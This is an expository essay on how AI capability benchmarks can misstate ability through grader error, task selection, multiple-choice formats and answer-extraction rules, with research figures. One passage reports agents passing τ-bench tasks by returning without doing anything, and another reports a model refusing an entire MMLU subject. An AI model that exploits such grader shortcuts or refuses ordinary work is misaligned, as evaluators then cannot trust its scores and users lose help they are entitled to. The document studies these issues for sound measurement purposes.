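# Whether AI capability evaluations are biased by the outputs that are easiest to observe

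## Capability, observable outputs and what a score measures

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as solve mathematics problems, write software or operate a website. Most evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which let different developers report comparable numbers. Developers use the scores to decide where to direct further training, and the scores also matter to regulators. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

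A capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions. Evaluators cannot observe it directly, so they rely on observable outputs, the parts of the system's behaviour that a test records and scores, such as a letter, a number, a block of JSON (a strict data format) or a program that passes its tests. Some outputs are much easier to record and score than others, and test designers prefer the easier ones. That preference can make measured capability too high or too low, depending on the test.

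Scoring mistakes happen in both directions. A false positive is a failure that the grader (the rule, program, model or person that turns an output into a score) records as a success, and a false negative is a success that it records as a failure. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* (ddkang) describes a false positive on WebArena, a benchmark for agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a terminal or browser. An agent asked to calculate how long a route takes answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the grader marked this correct although the right answer was 63 minutes. A false negative occurred on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, when an agent took the right actions on a website but failed because the grader checked for a page element named "search-date" that the site no longer had. *WebArena Verified*, a later re-evaluation, audited all 812 WebArena tasks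 and replaced the loose text matching with stricter comparisons.

### From capability to score

Several steps lie between a capability and a score. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use the addition of two-digit numbers as an example. An evaluator first decides what counts as adding by choosing pairs of numbers, such as 23 and 34, and a condition for success, here that the output equals the sum. The next step is elicitation, the prompting, tools and effort used to bring out a model's best performance. A template turns the pair into a text such as "What is 23 + 34?", a tokenizer splits the text into units the model can process, and a sampling procedure picks the reply from the probabilities the model computes. The response may be a bare number or a page of working. The evaluator keeps part of it as the recorded output, perhaps the last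 number, and the grader compares that with 57. The score is the share of pairs marked correct.

Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its parameters and architecture, and count everything else in this chain as background conditions. These conditions greatly affect scores. Putting worked examples in the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning and changing how the text is split into tokens have all raised scores without changing the model.

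In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for an agent benchmark's scores to reflect capability. A benchmark has outcome validity when the grader returns a positive result if and only if the agent completed the task. It has task validity when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Task validity fails if a shortcut lets an incapable agent succeed or a broken tool stops a capable one. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity. In the part of OSWorld that uses Chrome, changes to websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks, and the best open-source agent's score was 28 percentage points too low.

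Both conditions concern tasks already in the benchmark. Another bias enters earlier, when designers choose tasks only because their outputs are easy to grade. A benchmark could satisfy both conditions on every task and still leave out most of the work that people care about. Detecting this second bias requires different evidence, because regrading a sample of outputs by hand will show whether the grader misreads them but not whether tasks are missing.

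### The arithmetic of grader error

Simple arithmetic shows how much a misreading grader can do. Let c be the true success rate, the share of tasks at which the model really succeeds in the test. Let f be the share of those successes that the grader records as successes, and g the share of the failures that it also records as successes. The expected score is

S = cf + (1 − c)g

The first term is the successes that the grader catches, and the second is the failures that it lets through.

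A hypothetical model succeeds at 60% of the tasks, but the grader misses some of its correct answers because of how they are phrased (c = 0.60, f = 0.90, g = 0.02). Its score is 0.540 + 0.008 = 0.548. A second model succeeds at only 30%, but its answers are nearly always in the expected form and its failures often look like successes (c = 0.30, f = 0.98, g = 0.40). Its score is 0.294 + 0.280 = 0.574. The second model ranks higher despite being weaker, and almost half of its score comes from failures graded as successes.

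This reversal requires the grader to have different error rates for the two models. If f and g are the same for both, then S = g + c(f − g). As long as f is larger than g, the better model still scores higher, and grader error only shrinks the gap between the scores. Grader error is therefore a much smaller problem for rankings when its rates are the same for every model than when they depend on how a model tends to write or act.

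Zhu and colleagues found a value of g almost as high as 0.40 in τ-bench, which tests agents that deal with customers under a company's rules. By design, 38% of the airline tasks are impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow to be changed, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. The grader checks that the database is the same afterwards, so an agent that returns immediately, without looking anything up, passes 38% of the tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. An agent that cannot read the ticketing rules has no ability to apply them, even if leaving the ticket alone was arguably the right outcome. On that reading, its c is zero and its whole score is g.

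The formula also shows that one grader can err in both directions. The error in the score is S − c = (1 − c)g − c(1 − f). A model that never succeeds scores g, which is too high, and a model that always succeeds scores f, which is too low. With f = 0.90 and g = 0.02 the two errors cancel when c is about 0.17; with f = 0.98 and g = 0.40 they cancel only at about 0.95. A benchmark that overstates the models of one year may understate their successors with no change to the grader at all. (Anyone who knew f and g could solve the equation for c, though finding them takes separate work.)

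Task selection needs a separate calculation, because c is an average over only the tasks the designers included. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program can grade 40% of the tasks in some job, and that a model succeeds at 80% of those and 50% of the rest. A test limited to the gradable tasks will give 80% even with a perfect grader, but the model's success rate over the whole job is 62%. If the model did better on the tasks that no program can grade, the test would understate its success rate instead. Measures built on a task set, including time horizons, have the same problem. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

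Benchmarks may never cover some abilities. Harding and Sharadin call these abilities "benchmark-resistant" and give the examples of making new scientific or mathematical discoveries, writing beautiful poetry and organising one particular person's calendar. Nobody can specify in advance, independently of the person judging, what success at these would look like.

### Which claims a score can support

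Psychologists have long dealt with this kind of problem, since nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly either. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. A criterion is something an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook. A construct is an abstraction, such as mathematical reasoning, that an evaluator can only measure indirectly, through proxies.

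Their example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. From that result, one might claim that the system can also answer the textbook's questions, or that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. The textbook claim is close to the result, because both sets of problems call on similar techniques. The claim about reasoning goes much further and needs much more evidence. On this account, validity is a property of a claim and its evidence together, so a benchmark that measures reasoning badly may still support a narrower claim well.

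Content validity is the extent to which a test's tasks cover all the important parts of an ability. Selecting tasks because they are easy to grade reduces content validity, since the test leaves out the parts that don't produce a convenient output. Convergent validity is the extent to which a test agrees with other tests of the same construct. This agreement is reassuring only if the tests record different kinds of output. Two multiple-choice exams may agree partly because both reward skill at picking answer letters, and grading code that misparses one kind of answer will make the same error in every benchmark that uses it.

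*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of language model benchmarks, examines how designers handle these matters in practice. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept 445. For each benchmark, the reviewers answered 21 questions about what it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made from it.

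| What the benchmarks record and how they score it | Used at least in part | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | 46.4% | 17.8% |
| Multiple choice | 40.0% | 18.5% |
| Short free response (a few words) | 38.5% | 13.2% |
| Structured output such as JSON | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Scoring by exact match | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Scoring by a language model as judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Scoring by human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

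The counts from Bean and colleagues are consistent with the suspicion that convenience influences how benchmarks are designed. Exact match, where the output must equal a stored answer, is the easiest way to grade, and four in five benchmarks use it. Free response is the most common format, yet only 13.0% of benchmarks involve human ratings. Fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks. Readily available datasets supplied all the tasks in 12.3% of benchmarks and some of the tasks in another 27.0%. The reviewers illustrate the danger with AIME, an American mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a score on them would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

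Only 53.4% of the reviewed articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures describe how people build benchmarks and do not measure how wrong the scores are. A multiple-choice test with exact matching, for example, may be quite accurate for its purpose. The reviewers agreed with one another only moderately, with a mean agreement of 0.524 on the 46 papers that two people coded, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The sample ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

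### Competence and performance

If the grader reads every output correctly and the tasks are a fair sample, then a recorded failure is a real failure, and c is right. But the model may still have the ability the test was meant to measure.

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply it to machines as developmental psychologists apply it to infants. When psychologists show babies a puppet show, the babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. Babies still drop their toys because their poor motor control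 hides this knowledge. Psychologists could detect it by measuring looking time, an output that infants can produce.

Testing a different output can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might be entirely due to the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired its syntax. Firestone treats this as much better evidence that chimpanzees lack language than their failure to speak.

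One of his machine cases depends entirely on which outputs are permitted. An image classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot answer "black and white bars" when shown a pattern of visual noise. Instead, it confidently labels certain patterns as, say, a crossword puzzle, which looks absurd. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, their choices agreed with the machine's more often than chance would predict.

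Psychologists use the term "auxiliary task demands" for features of a task that create difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the effect of these demands by testing the same ability with two outputs. For grammar, they put two sentences in a prompt and told the model to respond with 1 or 2 for the more correct one. They also compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences, which removes the need to interpret an instruction about grammar. They made a similar comparison for predicting the last word of a passage. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared writing out the answer with choosing among fixed options.

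The researchers tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the less demanding method generally gave better results. The difference between methods, or "demand gap", was larger for weaker models. The interaction between model size and method was statistically significant in three of the four domains; the exception was reflective reasoning, where the right answer requires overriding an intuitive one. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the easier method also revealed abilities earlier in training. A demanding output format can thus exaggerate the difference in ability between small and large models, or make an ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain size.

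This result is limited to 13 base models, which lack the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Based on the study's trend, the gap should be smaller in today's far more capable systems. The gap can also reverse. Hu and Frank cite work by West and colleagues in which models were better at writing answers than at choosing among options, perhaps because the wrong options were deliberately tempting.

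Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give a wider list of obstacles in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. Besides auxiliary demands, they include limits on computation, as when a model fails if it must answer at once but succeeds if it can write out its reasoning first, and interference inside the network, where one learned mechanism disturbs another that would have solved the problem. They also object that researchers are quick to say that a language model's success does not prove competence, but much slower to say that its failure does not disprove it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises a related worry: evaluators who excuse human slips as performance errors need a reason for not excusing those of models.

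The distinction can be used to excuse any failure, and Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute that shows how hard it is to draw. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched average human performance on analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then found that performance fell when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool and which is not part of analogy. Whether that reply succeeds depends on what one thinks analogy includes.

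An experiment can sometimes settle such a dispute. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, measures success at a task under three conditions: with no help, with correct results from the prerequisite steps, and with deliberately wrong results from those steps. If success rises sharply when the model receives the correct results, the earlier steps caused the failure. If success hardly changes, the model probably lacks the ability itself. When a model cannot reply in the required form, evaluators can examine the probabilities it assigns to alternative completions, as Hu and Frank did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports this for a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can keep track of what another person wrongly believes. A base model that could not answer in the test's format may still show the competence in those probabilities.

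### Capability as reliable performance

Many people who build and test models treat a capability as reliable performance under stated conditions, with no hidden competence behind it. Harding and Sharadin call this the "orthodox analysis" and believe that most machine learning practitioners hold it. On this analysis, a model can do something if and only if it does it reliably under some set of background conditions. The view is appealing because every term refers to something an evaluator can run and count, and no one has to decide what an ability such as analogy really includes.

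Researchers differ, however, on what "reliably" means. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's reach if the chance of success on one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets the bar for practical impossibility at about 0.023, roughly the highest success rate still compatible with 128 failures in a row. A problem that a model solves in 2% of attempts is therefore within reach by the first standard but has effectively no chance of being solved by the second, even though fifty attempts would give about a 64% chance of at least one solution.

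A single pass rate can also be ambiguous, because different patterns of success can produce the same number. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that attempts ten tasks four times each. If it solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four, its pass rate is 60%. If it solves nine tasks at least once but none on all four attempts, its pass rate could also be 60%, with 24 successes in 40 attempts. The ceiling, the share of tasks it can solve at least once, is 60% in the first case and 90% in the second. The floor, the share it solves every time, is 60% in the first case and 0% in the second.

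Harding and Sharadin think the orthodox analysis is incomplete for a different reason, which is that a model can succeed by coincidence. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. They therefore count an output only if the best explanation for it is that it was directed at the task, which they call "trying". The behavioural test for this is whether the answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. The evaluator discards outputs that fail this test before computing a success rate, and the more outputs are discarded, the less that rate can establish.

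These views differ most clearly on how to interpret a failed test. Suppose a model solves a set of logic problems in plain text but fails the same problems when it must answer in JSON. Someone who believes in competence would say that the model can do the logic and that the JSON version also measured something else. On the orthodox analysis, the model also has the ability, because success under one set of conditions is enough, but this means only that it succeeds in plain text and not in JSON. Harding and Sharadin would first ask whether the failed outputs were attempts to solve the logic problems.

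A company whose software reads only JSON can't use a model that fails in that format, whichever view of capability is right. Zhu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to agents, counting it as a true failure when an agent ignores a format the task specifies. But one such failure isn't enough for someone who wants to know whether the model could help with dangerous work. Harding and Sharadin observe that for some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, success in any situation may be cause for concern, so an evaluator who has seen a model fail in one format still has to try the others.

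## Multiple-choice letters and written answers

A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, one of the smallest outputs a test can record. Frederick J. Kelly introduced the format in 1916 as a quick and objective alternative to grading essays, according to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025). Kelly later warned that such tests reduce learning to finding shortcuts. The format suits language model evaluation for the same reasons it suited schools. A program can compare the letter with a stored key using very little computation, two evaluators who grade the same letters will get the same score, and nobody has to decide whether an unusual phrasing is close enough to the right answer.

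The best-known multiple-choice benchmark is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, with four options each. People rarely ask models questions in this format. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a study of user conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions.

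### Two ways to read the letter

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or character) that could come next. In likelihood scoring, an evaluator compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. Alternatively, the evaluator can let the model write a reply, but then needs rules for finding the answer letter in a long text.

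The two methods can disagree on a single question. In an example from Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the correct letter is the most probable of the four, but the most probable token overall is "Zygote". Likelihood scoring marks the model correct, but if the model has to write its answer, it writes "Zygote" and is marked wrong.

A chat model may begin its reply with "Sure", so the letter probabilities at the first position can be a poor guide to the letter it eventually writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the two differed in six open chat models. On MMLU, they differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B and 13.2% for Llama 2 70B. The 7B model scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on first-token probabilities. Written answers did not always score higher, however. The 7B model refused to answer any question in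 MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it failed that subject completely in writing, while its probabilities still yielded letters. A related study, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more robust to changes in the prompt.

Evaluators can also score the text of each option instead of its letter. On sentence-completion tasks, *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports much lower scores from letters than from the text of the continuations. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) removed the question format and turned each option into a plain statement. They counted the statement to which the model assigned the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its answer. They tested 95 models, with 0.1 billion to 104 billion parameters, on 88,910 questions. Small models often scored higher with this method than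 when choosing a letter, while large models scored far higher with letters.

A graph of letter scores against model size therefore reflects both knowledge and skill at choosing from a list. This resembles the demand gap that Hu and Frank found. Statement likelihood is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because it depends on wording and most models in the study gave their first and second choices nearly equal probability.

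### One exam, three scores

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face traced the difference to the programs used to run the test. The original program, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compared the probabilities the model assigned to the four answer letters. Stanford's program, HELM, had the model produce a letter. The leaderboard used the Harness, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together. The prompts also differed slightly.

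| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B's score fell 15 points although the model and the questions stayed the same. Falcon 40B ranked third of these five models under two of the programs and first under the Harness. The two weakest models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to pick a letter, and about 7 points higher when the Harness scored full answers. They may have learned some answers without being able to match them to letters, or the wording of the correct options may have raised their scores.

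EleutherAI then changed the Harness to match the original program, but comparisons remained difficult. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard with standard prompts and published every prompt and prediction. The problem now seems smaller, at least on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* found that testing libraries still use different prompts and settings for GPQA-Diamond, but developers' reported scores match those of independent runs.

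### Guessing and elimination

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses at random among k options on the rest. Its expected score is

score = K + (1 − K)/k

With K = 0.6 and k = 4, the score is 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.70. This is the earlier formula for grader error with f = 1 and g = 1/k for every model, so random guessing does not change the models' order. An evaluator can also correct for guessing by calculating K = (k × score − 1)/(k − 1).

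The correction fails when a model can rule out some of the options. If the model above can always eliminate two of the three wrong options, it guesses correctly on half the questions it can't answer and scores 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.80. The correction then gives K = 0.73, which is 13 points too high. Eliminating options takes some knowledge, but less than producing the answer. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) found that a model may choose the correct option and still accept some of the wrong ones as correct.

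Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much models gain from eliminating wrong options. They took groups of questions that share a context, such as five questions about one passage, and pooled all 20 options into one list. The model had to assign a different option to each question. Pooling makes elimination harder because the list includes options that are correct for neighbouring questions. It should not lower the accuracy of a model that recognises the right answers, provided that no other option in the pool fits the question. The researchers call the accuracy lost through pooling the "elimination credit".

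On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, the credit was 3 points for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model tested, and 24 points for the weakest. The gap between them grew from 25 points on the ordinary test to 46 on the pooled one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points on the ordinary test but trailed it by 2 on the pooled one. The longer prompt does not seem to be the cause, because every text model did at least as well as on the ordinary test when the researchers filled the pool with correct answers to unrelated questions.

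The pool also allowed the researchers to test whether a model detects that the right answer is missing, which an ordinary exam cannot do. After they removed two of every five correct answers and allowed the reply "none", seven of the eight open-weight models still gave an answer to between 87% and 100% of the questions whose correct answer had been removed. Adding "none of these" to the options of an ordinary question made every model decline more often, but ten of the eleven text models also declined more questions that they could have answered.

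Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options, and reached a different conclusion about which models benefit most from them. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options before working on the problem. The gap was even larger for reasoning models, which are trained to write out their working before they answer. Adding the expected gain from guessing to the written scores did not remove the advantage for most models. Solving the problem and then picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

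The two studies are compatible. Eltahir and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could, and their pooled list still contains the right answer. A model that solves an equation by trying each option would therefore keep most of its score after pooling, although it might fail without any options. Part of the gap that Raman and colleagues found may also come from correct written answers being marked wrong, because the program that graded them had strict rules about rounding and format. Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice remained a good proxy for written performance if the model did its reasoning before seeing the options.

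### Answers without questions

Some sets of options let a model find the answer without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), models sometimes inferred from the options what the question asked for, such as a characteristic of penguins.

To test how much information the options contain, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They then tested it on questions outside its training set.

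| Benchmark | Accuracy without the question | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro (with images) | 51% | 10% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and a language model wrote many of the added wrong options. In one of its chemistry questions, nine options are in joules per kelvin and the correct option is "0" with no unit. In a biology question, the correct option is a much longer list than the others. The result on GoldenSwag, which its creators made by filtering an older benchmark to reduce such problems, was 93%.

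These figures show how much a model could learn from the options, but a model that sees the whole question may not rely on cues in them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B reached only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. However, a better classifier might find cues that this one missed. The guessing formula can't correct for these cues, because how much they help depends on the benchmark and the model.

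### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options and having the model write its answer. A second model then receives the question, the written answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers match. More commonly, a model used as a judge has no reference answer and must work out whether the written answer is right.

The study compared grading methods using Scott's π, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. If two graders agree on a share P of the answers and would agree on a share E by chance, then π = (P − E)/(1 − E). For example, two graders who each mark 70% of answers correct would agree on 58% by chance, so an actual agreement of 85% gives a π of 0.64.

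The first comparison used the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. The researchers graded Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and compared each result with the program's grading of the model's written answers.

| Grading method on MATH | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |
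| DeepSeek v3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Likelihood of each option, without listing the options | 0.07 |

In 85% of the disagreements between multiple choice and the program, the model chose the right option but could not write the right answer. Judging each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its π was only 0.43. Two methods can therefore give a model similar overall accuracy but differ on which questions it can answer.

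No program can check the answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, so two of the researchers graded responses from four leading models by hand, 800 on the first benchmark and 792 on the second. They kept only the questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and to have a single right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. The best of the matching models agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Judges without a reference did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest judges' errors were false positives. The human graders and the matching models used the same reference answers, so agreement between the two cannot reveal errors in those answers.

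The change of format altered the rankings. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Small commercial chat models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Some of these changes were statistically significant, but the order of closely matched models on GPQA-Diamond is uncertain because a score near 60% on 126 questions has a standard error of about 4 points.

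Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20% across models, and the best model reached only 60%. Models had previously appeared close to the maximum score on this exam, and the lower scores left room to measure further progress.

Answer matching does not work for the many multiple-choice questions that make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following is correct?" Removing unsuitable questions cut the datasets by more than half overall. The remaining MMLU-Pro questions included far fewer from law, history and psychology, so the written version covers a narrower range of knowledge. The researchers also did not test whether a model could gain undeserved credit by answering vaguely or giving several answers at once.

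### The case for multiple choice

Defenders of multiple choice point to its speed, reproducibility and stable results. *EQUATOR* (2025) summarises experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which one model took 7 hours to write answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13 minutes to answer a four-option version. Scores on the four-option version changed little when the researchers varied the wrong options and their order, and correlated strongly with scores on written answers.

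Multiple choice is cheaper when evaluators read the letter probabilities in a single step, but not when the model reasons first. Chandak and colleagues compared total costs for 17 models and found answer matching no more expensive than multiple choice, even with a large matching model. When given options, the models tended to solve the problem, find that their answer was not listed, and then try again or check the options one by one.

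Reproducibility is a stronger argument for multiple choice. A letter is unambiguous, and a fixed answer key will give it the same grade in ten years. A model that compares written answers with a reference answer can be nearly as consistent if its weights are public and its settings are fixed, and Chandak and colleagues found no significant changes in ranking between three such matchers. They still suggest reporting multiple-choice scores too, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only when a matcher grades it.

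The evidence on stability is mixed. *ABCD* (2026) found that many models did best on MMLU-Pro with the options in their original order and scored substantially lower when the correct answer moved even slightly. In the pooling experiments, the correlation between model ranks on the ordinary and pooled tests was 0.87 to 0.97 for text but only 0.65 to 0.82 for images and video. Multiple choice seems adequate for separating strong models from weak ones, but much less adequate for ranking models a few points apart.

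Better questions would help with some of these problems. *BenchMarker* (2026) tested ten models and found higher accuracy on contaminated questions, which models may have memorised, but lower accuracy on questions that broke two or more rules of good question writing, so a badly written exam can understate what a model knows. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) would keep multiple choice where it is useful and borrow remedies from education, including scoring rules that discourage guessing. For most purposes, they prefer tests in which the model constructs and explains its answer.

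### Comparisons on newer models

Newer models still show a gap between formats. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave models the same GPQA-Diamond questions with and without options, and a panel of five models graded the written answers against the reference answers. For the 11 models with results in both formats, mean accuracy fell from 66% with options to 51% without them, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%.

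The guessing formula accounts for much of the first drop but little of the second. Correcting 66% for random guessing gives 55%, 4 points above the corresponding written score, while correcting 91% gives 88%, still 11 points above its written score. This fits Raman and colleagues' finding that answer options help strong models in ways beyond lucky guessing. Some of the remaining gap may come from questions that are ambiguous without their options, since Chandak and colleagues judged only 126 of the 198 questions suitable for written answers.

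Chen also counted the questions that every model got wrong. On the written version, all 18 models in the full pool failed the same 10 of the 79 questions that had complete results. On the multiple-choice version, the share was close to zero. Guessing could account for much of this contrast, because 18 models guessing independently among four options would all miss a question only about 0.6% of the time.

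*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on 150 questions about one day's news, first with five answer options and then with none. GPT-5 scored about 15% lower without options, a typical drop for the stronger models. The main comparisons between models held in both formats.

The measured gap also depends on how strictly the written answers are graded. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) compared the formats on questions about videos, using a judge that rated written answers from 0 to 100. The higher the rating a written answer needed to count as correct, the larger the advantage of multiple choice. The reference answer was the text of the correct option, so a model that identified the right event but described it differently could lose credit.

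Written answers sometimes score higher than multiple-choice answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested five models on matched items in both formats. Multiple-choice scores were 9.2 points higher on MMLU, but 4.8 points lower on a test of social bias and 19.6 points lower on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A program extracted the letters and a language model judged the written replies, so each gap combines a change of format with a change of grader.

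## Answer extraction and required output formats

When a model reasons before it answers, a program usually has to find the final answer in the model's text, a step called answer extraction. Most testing programs use regular expressions, or regexes, which are patterns that match strings of characters, such as the words "The answer is" followed by a letter. An evaluator can also require structured output, a response in a fixed format such as JSON, so that a program can read the answer directly. With either method, a model can get no credit for a correct answer.

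### One reply, five readings

Suppose a physics question asks for the final temperature of a cup of water. The options are (A) 20 °C, (B) 25 °C, (C) 30 °C and (D) 35 °C, and B is correct. A model ends its reply like this, with the letter D in bold: "For a cup that loses no heat, **D** is correct. This cup loses heat, so the result must be (B). The correct answer is: 25 °C."

A human grader would mark this invented reply correct. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared five extraction rules, and the table shows what each would return from the reply.

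| Rule | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| strict-match | Text after an exact phrase such as "The answer is" | Nothing |
| flexible-extract | The last letter in parentheses | B |
| instructed-format | A letter after "answer:", in a form the prompt asks for | Nothing |
| answer-is-correct | Phrases such as "X is correct", with the letter in bold | D |
| last-extract | The last capital from A to D that stands alone | C |

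Only flexible-extract returns the right answer. Strict-match fails because the word "correct" comes before "answer", answer-is-correct returns an option that the model considered and rejected, and last-extract returns the C from "°C". Jo and colleagues show a real reply from the model Qwen3-32B with similar problems. It gave the text of the right option in mathematical markup, and last-extract again returned a C from a unit.

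An extraction rule that finds nothing can only cause false negatives, but one that picks up a stray letter can also cause false positives if that letter happens to be the right answer. Questions that ask which statement is *not* correct are especially difficult, because a rule that searches for the word "correct" may return a true statement that the model discussed before answering.

### Changed rankings and a second pass

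Jo and colleagues ran five open reasoning models on MMLU and scored them with each of the five rules. Among the three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model ranked first under strict-match, followed by the 32-billion and 14-billion models. Under answer-is-correct, the 14-billion model ranked first and the 8-billion model last. Scores differed even more between rules on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% with strict-match and 72.1% with the rule built into EleutherAI's Harness. The rankings changed because f, in the earlier formula for grader error, differed between models.

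The researchers proposed a method they call answer regeneration. The evaluator gives the model the original question and its own full reply, adds the word "Answer:", and switches off its reasoning mode. The model then restates its answer in a few characters. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can use likelihood scoring at that point.

| Model on MMLU | Best extraction rule | Answer regeneration | Gain (points) |
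|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 87.1% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8% | 85.0% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 83.3% | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.8% | 68.8% | 4.0 |
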